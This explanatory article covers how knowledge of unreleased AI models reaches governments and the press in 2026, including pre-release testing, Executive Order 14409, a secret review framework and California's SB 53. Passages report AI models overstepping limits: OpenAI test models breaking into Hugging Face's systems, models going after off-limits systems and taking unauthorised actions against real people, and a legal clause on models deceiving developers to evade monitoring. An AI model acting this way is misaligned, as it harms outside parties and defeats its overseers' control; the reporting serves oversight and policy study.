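# Inside information about AI capabilities: how it reaches governments and the press, and how to judge it

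## What AI companies know before the public does

Inside information about AI capabilities is what people in or close to an AI company know about its models' abilities before anyone else does. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and can then write, reason, program and, when given tools, carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. By the time a company releases a model to the public, its staff have often worked with it for weeks or months. Some of what they know reaches governments through testing arrangements, legal reports and private briefings, and some reaches reporters. The rest stays inside the company until release or is never disclosed.

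Here, an unreleased model is one that a company has trained and may be using itself but has not offered to the public. Internal use means using such a model in the company's own work, such as research or coding. Some writers on AI policy define these terms differently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside a company, such as running experiments or generating training data, whether or not customers can also buy them. It matters whether an unreleased model is in internal use, because it may sit idle after a week of tests or it may be writing much of the code for its successor.

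### Why the gap exists

A company that trains models continuously is always testing models newer than the ones it sells. Many of these never become products. Anthropic trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, as the company explained in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

AI companies start using promising versions of their models at once. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that Anthropic apparently used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in-house before release, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.5. A strong model speeds up the research that produces the next one, which gives a company a reason to use it early and possibly to keep it to itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) therefore describes internal use as upstream of the public products, with choices that no outsider can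 scrutinise setting the pace of what customers later receive. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release, though this is a small group guessing about the future. One participant suggested a commercial motive. Rivals can train cheaper models on the outputs of a public one, a practice called distillation, so a company may prefer to distil its best model itself and sell the result.

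Safety testing adds more time. OpenAI spent six months on it before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties precautions to risk. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and acknowledged having delayed parts of its development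 and release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). Such delays keep a nearly finished model from the public for longer, but they also slow work on its successors inside the company, so their net effect on the gap is not obvious.

AI companies tend to release models in stages. In March 2026, after a data leak exposed a draft announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was already testing a model called Mythos and wanted to proceed with extra caution because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic published the system card (2026), the model's technical and safety document, on 7 April. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily and some customers had access, but the general public did not. Even a public launch may not give the public all the capabilities that insiders have. Anthropic's later Fable 5 has filters that detect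 cyber work and hand it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5, which lacks those filters, scores far higher at skills such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

Finally, a company may decide not to release a model at all. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an internal model, "Model 2", for coding, agentic work and data generation. The model was apparently stronger than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to offer it externally. Axios noted that Model 2's improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year.

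### How large the gap is

Outsiders can put dates on the gap only when a company publishes something an unreleased model did. The clearest case of 2026 is the unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction yields at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ = 0.014 works. The best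 known upper limit grows as *n*^(4/3).

The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI released both, along with an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but did not name the model or say how many problems were in the collection.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the OpenAI team had put the question to the model about two weeks before the May announcement. During those two weeks, only OpenAI and anyone it had asked to check the argument knew the result. How long the public then waited for a comparable model depends on what counts as comparable. One candidate is GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than half a century old. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved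 another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed the proof to the model's full public release. OpenAI was quoting prices for Sol by 1 August, so if Sol counts, the wait was at most 73 days. But proving one hard conjecture does not establish that Sol could have settled the other. Astra is the safer comparison, and it arrived 106 days after the May announcement.

The exact model behind the May proof may never reach the public. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, identified the unit distance model as the intruder. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model with a key role in the breach had since been switched off. OpenAI had not publicly named that model, but if both accounts are right and concern the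 same one, the model behind the proof will not be released.

A second case is easier to measure because the company named the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from "an internal version of Astra" on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to it on 1 August, 33 days before Astra's release. Willison also noticed that the paper included no count of the problems on which OpenAI had spent similar sums without success.

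Both intervals start at publication, so they understate how long insiders had known. They also don't measure the difference in ability. *GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's new model with Sol, which gives an idea of what its staff had and its customers lacked just before release. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6% and Sol 83.0%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, they scored 57.9% and 37.3%. But their scores were close on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (74.1% and 72.7%), and on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many tests (61.2 and 60.9, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 above both at 65.7). A company can be far ahead of its own public products in one field and about level with them in another, so an insider who describes an internal model as "far ahead" without naming the field has left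 out something essential.

The gap had not closed by the end of the year. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude, Anthropic's model family, had made a major improvement on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis. A proof followed in November. That month, insiders also told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

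### Who knows what

Insiders can have very different information about the same model. Researchers who run the training see it first, through training curves, which plot the model's error, or its score on practice tasks, against the amount of training so far. A curve that keeps improving is early evidence of a stronger model, but it doesn't show which jobs the model will be able to do. By OpenAI's account, the company based its August warning about Astra on evaluations from "the past few days" and on expert assessments, and reached its conclusion the night before it published. Anyone who had been watching Astra's curves until then presumably knew that the model was improving but did not yet have the cyber finding.

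Staff who use a model every day know how it handled their own tasks, but seldom how often it fails across thousands of others. Their impressions matter more now that formal tests have begun to miss improvements. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks, but in the same report admitted it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in ability. Fairly large groups of employees can have access to sensitive findings. When Anthropic blacked out passages of its risk report on Mythos Preview, it kept the full text available to its technical employees generally.

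Executives can combine test results with release dates, spending and dealings with governments, which hardly anyone below them can do. But they mostly work from other people's summaries, and they have the most to gain from how outsiders see the company.

Outside testers see what the company agrees to show them. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, listed its evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR had a version of the report with five passages that the public text omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is far more than a journalist gets, but it is still a selection, and testers cannot ask about a model they have not been told about.

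Investors have less direct access. Those negotiating a private funding round can ask for a demonstration, but the company chooses what to show. Shareholders in a listed company rely largely on what it tells the market. Spending plans and revenue are some indication of how confident management is, but they are poor evidence about any particular model.

What officials see depends on the arrangement. At a briefing, they see what the company chooses to present. Constantin reported that in late July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to preview the company's most powerful model for the Trump administration while pressing for its speedy approval. Government testers with pre-release access can use a model before the public can, and try things the company did not think to show. Such access is voluntary in the United States, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced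 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Legislators may have to request information by letter. One letter from the Office of Rep. Casar to Anthropic lists questions the company had not fully answered about its security incidents, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

The public learns about AI capabilities last. It finds out what a released model can do at launch or shortly after, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes, and has had little way of telling whether companies examine their internal models as thoroughly as released ones. Formal disclosure also arrives late. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so its newest information was a month old.

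### The government bodies

Five public bodies recur in any account of who gets early knowledge.

- **CAISSI**, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, known until 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
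- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** is the US agency for signals intelligence. It leads the work on classified cyber benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.
- **The Office of the National Cyber Director** coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House and has a part in the same work. Its head, Sean Cairncross, received an invitation to help manage CAISSI, according to a press report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
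- **AISI**, the AI Security Institute, tests advanced models for the British government. Its budget is about eight times CAISSI's $10 million a year, by the figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- **The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Results, judgements and forecasts

Information from an AI company, whoever the source is, may be a measured result, a judgement of what a model can do, or a forecast. Readers easily mistake one for another.

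A measured result comes from a procedure that someone could in principle repeat. The unit distance proof is an unusually good one, because a mathematician can check it without seeing the model. Benchmark scores are less reliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have met those flaws in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. All four scores are real measurements, but someone who had heard only the first would be badly misled. Results also depend on how a test is set up. On 1 September OpenAI reported that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after off-limits systems in 56% of tests. Two days later it reported 48% for what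 appears to be much the same test.

A company's judgement about a model goes beyond what its tests measured. To count as Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes expert-led tests involving a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The conclusion that Astra could compromise "many" critical systems is an inference from those tests, which may well be sound but was not tested directly. OpenAI worded its conclusion as a judgement, moving from "cannot rule out" in August to "now believe" in September. An insider who had heard of the August meeting and told a friend that Astra *had* reached the threshold would have overstated what the company knew at the time, even though the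 claim turned out to be right. Anthropic marks its judgements in a similar way, writing that it held its assessment of Fable 5.1's biological risks "with some uncertainty".

Forecasts are about models or effects that do not exist yet, so nobody inside or outside the company can check them when they are made. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote, "We expect models to soon drive most security work", without saying how soon. Such forecasts still draw on inside knowledge, because the company has seen the trends in its models' performance.

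The May announcement contained all three: a proof; a judgement that a model able to hold such an argument together has abilities useful in biology, engineering and medicine; and a forecast that AI was about to take "a very serious role" in the creative parts of research, especially AI research. The outside mathematicians had checked the proof. Some also praised the model's originality, which is useful expert opinion, but their checking did not cover the claims about medicine or the future of AI research.

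## Government access to models before release

US officials have had a formal way to examine unreleased models since 29 August 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave NIST's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now CAISI, access to the companies' major new models before and after public release. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two parties intend to cooperate but usually creates no legally enforceable duties. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre and the companies would study together how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and the centre would suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The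 Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer.

The agreements outlasted the administration that made them. The centre became CAISI under President Trump, and many expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it kept testing. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The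 agreements also cover testing after release, so the total does not show how often officials saw a model before release.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write an exploit may or may not be able to write one, and testers need a version that does not refuse to find out which is true. Government testers can therefore see abilities that ordinary customers will not get even after launch. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

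By late June, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to share its models with the government. Reuters relayed a New York Times report, based on four people familiar with the confidential request, that the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit them. The Commerce Department confirmed only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements, and Meta said it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, according to Quartz (2026). Meta had long published its Llama models openly, so officials could test them as soon as anyone else could. Muse Spark, launched in April, was not released openly, which made early access more valuable. Signing was legally voluntary, but few large companies can comfortably ignore a request from the administration that regulates them.

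### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The CAISI agreements link one small office to individual companies. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brought in the NSA and the White House and set up a separate process only for hacking. The legal news service Mondaq attributes the policy change to models that could find and exploit large numbers of serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

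Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build the process: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role.

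Their first task was a classified benchmarking process to assess "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the tests stay secret, with good reason. A published test could end up in models' training data, as OpenAI feared ExploitBench had in Astra's, and the models' scores would overstate their abilities. Attackers would also learn from a published test which abilities worry officials most.

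The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number and defines the term only by reference to cyber capabilities. A model that excelled at biology or AI research could fall outside Section 3 because it was mediocre at hacking. CAISI's voluntary agreements are broader, since they also cover biological and chemical weapons.

The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and others. Read literally, the phrase refers to the level of the threshold. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean that the director also decides which models qualify. Under the order's next paragraph, developers ask "the Federal Government", with no official named, whether a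 model meets the designation. On either reading, a developer that disagrees with the answer cannot check it by rerunning the test, because the test is classified.

A developer may ask for this ruling while the model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give officials access "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials could therefore get the model before the public by 30 days plus the time between the partner release and the public release. News reports often shorten this to 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so an offer of three days would fit the wording. Because the period is tied to a planned release, Section 3 sets no date by which officials should see a purely internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

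Developers and officials select the trusted partners together, with the stated aims of secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A bank with early access can look for holes in its own software before attackers have a model as strong. It also gains inside information, because it learns what the model can do before its competitors and the public do.

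Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Most of these protect the company. If a model were stolen, a rival or a foreign government would gain something the company had spent enormous sums to build, so officials must secure the systems they test on, guard against leaks by their own staff and limit what they do with the model. The same terms can stop officials from telling the public what they have seen. If officials broke the terms, the company would have no remedy under the order, because its closing provisions exclude any right enforceable in court against the government. The company would need a separate contract to have such a right.

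The last clause of Section 3 rules out using the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also denied, in a social media post, that it was conducting oversight of AI models. But the clause limits only Section 3. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers to force two Anthropic models off the market. Any company deciding whether to take part in the voluntary process knew that the government had other ways to stop it from selling a model.

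### The August framework

The administration had a version of the framework dated 31 July, a day before the deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not immediately explain how officials would report results or what metrics they would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the meeting as a review of the current draft and was unsure whether the text was final. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but one source said only a handful were in the room when officials went through the framework.

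The White House did not intend to publish its AI framework. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents therefore comes from unnamed people who attended a meeting about it or heard about the meeting. Several outlets gave similar accounts, but they may all rely on the same few people.

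By these accounts, the framework covers models that are closed (their developers do not publish the underlying parameters), have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. Nolan's source complained that officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies run the review, and they want models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). A late version is a better guide to what customers will receive, but officials get it later, possibly after the company's staff have used earlier versions for months.

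During the review, officials are to hold the model in a high-security environment and log access in detail. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month, which would be a large step because most rules on AI do not cover internal use. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, in line with the order's concern about insider risk. Nobody outside the process can tell which reading is right without the text.

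It is also hard to find out which companies have joined. In late August the NSA's deputy director told an audience that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a US non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to obtain the text under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request federal records, subject to a list of exemptions. On 7 August the group asked four agencies for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participants. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) stresses that it did not want the classified benchmarks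 or thresholds, only the procedures and terms around them.

The first release came within two weeks, but nearly all of the text on its 132 pages was redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from it beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four defendants, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives a fuller account and summarises the government's index of the withheld records.

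| Withheld records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 protects material that another statute, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, keeps secret. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice.

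The index shows that the rules for reviewing the most powerful AI models are seven pages long. It also shows that officials were clearing trusted partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before the framework's date, and were still doing so in mid-September. The partners' names come from confidential customer lists that went to the National Cyber Director's office, which suggests that companies propose partners from among their own customers. The government pointed only to a draft order from before the signing as the legal basis for the arrangement, and it claims that draft is privileged.

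### The arguments over secrecy

In the order's opening section, the administration argues that advanced AI creates new national security problems and that officials should handle them by working with companies, because "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle innovation. It gave much less explanation for keeping the framework private. The White House declined to comment when Axios reported the plan. An unnamed official, quoted in the complaint, said only that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The administration did not give specific reasons until the October letter, which warned of "grave damage to national security" from unauthorised disclosure and cited the confidentiality of the customer lists.

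These reasons are stronger for some records than for others. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help spies or thieves find a weakly defended copy. The companies also have a commercial interest in hiding their customers' names from rivals. Withholding the seven-page framework is harder to justify. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Either someone classified it later or the official spoke imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims as of early November.

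Protect Democracy mainly argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that outsiders cannot check whether a company received early access on merit or through favouritism. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the public cannot see how officials decide. The complaint also raises a practical safety concern. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but researchers working on remedies cannot tell whether the government's review tests for the same behaviour.

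Smaller developers of open models told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. They also fear that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules. The second fear has some basis, because OpenAI's chief executive visited the White House to discuss the details of the tests only days before officials announced that they were final.

People who otherwise want very different policies dislike the secrecy. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that the arrangement was becoming a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants stronger federal oversight but would put it in a civilian agency,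 where people can question it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Publishing the framework would resolve their shared complaint but would not settle whether the review should be lighter or heavier.

Outsiders can learn little from a company's statement that the government has reviewed its model, because they don't know what the review involves, how long it lasted or whether a model can fail it. CAISSI's own results are not much help either, because ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November.

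### Three gaps in coverage

On 9 July, before the framework existed, the Congressional Research Service identified three weaknesses in the order: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

So far the leading developers appear willing to cooperate. What happened to Anthropic in June gives them reason to, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that episode affects compliance. But participation has drawbacks for a company. Officials may ask probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to make it misbehave. The government then stores sensitive details in systems that hackers target. A company could also join the framework without mentioning a particular model, and the voluntary process has no obvious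 way to detect this.

The reported exclusion of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is the clearest case of narrow criteria. Nolan notes that it would omit the models that worry Washington most, those from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Early access arguably matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a company can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it after launch, but nobody can recall an open model's parameters once people have copied them. The Chinese developers might well have ignored an American invitation anyway, and officials can still test their models after release. NIST records that CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

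Thirty days is short compared with the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, and OpenAI had far more staff who knew the model than any government office has. A month may be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but it leaves little time to follow up a surprising result or notice behaviour that appears only after long use. The agencies are also short of resources. The order provides no new money, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has lost a third of its staff.

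Congress could make tests compulsory. On 14 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Even if the law required testing, officials would still have to decide which models to cover and how long to examine them.

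### Sharing access with Britain

The 2024 agreements assumed that American and British testers would work together. Britain's AISI has since become an important tester of American models in its own right. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and without key cyber safeguards, then disclosed that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. But nearly all the models it most wants to test belong to American companies, and its access to them became a diplomatic issue in the autumn of 2026.

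Executive Order 14409 does not mention foreign governments, and in August Axios could not establish whether any would qualify as trusted partners. If Britain's AISI did qualify, it would have to wait for the US review to end. A company that gave US officials the full 30 days and planned to launch the next day would have to delay the launch to give AISI any time with the model before its public release.

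In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI before a US review. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration, when asked why, answered, "Because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) gives a more specific explanation, that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This argument is coherent if a model can find serious flaws in American software, since the model or its findings could leak from each additional holder. It is weaker against AISI in particular, which had already handled powerful American models with their safeguards off. Trump had also objected to "globalist" organisations interfering with American models, which suggests that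 the motive was partly political.

Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), relaying Politico's account in Russian, reports that the companies did not resist. After the request, Anthropic limited AISI's access to its new model Claude Mythos 5.1. But the request does not easily explain an earlier refusal. On 9 September, about two weeks before news of the request, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the later case as the second in a month. The administration may have made its wishes known privately before the request became public, or Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the first refusal.

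The US position lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news and added that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions, so the public account of the reversal depends on the Telegraph's reporting. The reversal removes an obstacle but does not require any company to submit a model, and Anthropic had turned AISI down at least once before the obstacle was publicly known.

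## Legal reporting duties and protection for employees

The testing arrangements in the United States, including those under Executive Order 14409, all depend on companies' consent. But for about a year, companies had to tell the federal government about unreleased models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The department's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to compel industry to supply information for national defence.

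Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how they protected the runs and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

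This duty did not depend on a model's release. Companies had to disclose planned training runs, so officials could learn of a model before it existed. They could also see test results for models that never went on sale. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's order, but the compulsory reports did not return.

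### California's SB 53

States have since filled part of the gap, starting with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", which has more duties and is the only kind of developer that faces fines.

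Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

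A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, usually in the system card, but this gives officials no advance notice. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as release, so a company can give CAISI early access without publishing anything.

A separate clause requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer may set another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The clause applies even to a model used only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

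Even so, California's officials get much less than federal officials did under the 2023 order. They receive only a summary of risk, without the test results or an account of what the model can do. OpenAI's model could disprove Erdős's conjecture without giving the company anything to report, because a result in geometry poses no danger. The company also decides when to carry out an assessment, within the limits of its own framework. With three months between summaries, a model could enter internal use just after one and be on sale before the next.

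Accidents have shorter deadlines. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
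- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last can oblige a company to report before anyone has come to harm.

These definitions had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face. The state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). That conclusion fits the law's wording, since nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the deception clause concerns a model deceiving its own developer. An earlier draft might have covered more. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators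 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that late amendments limited reportable incidents to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reports that, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

Another weakness of the 15-day reporting period is that it starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets a later deadline. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says this was days after the event and alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs.

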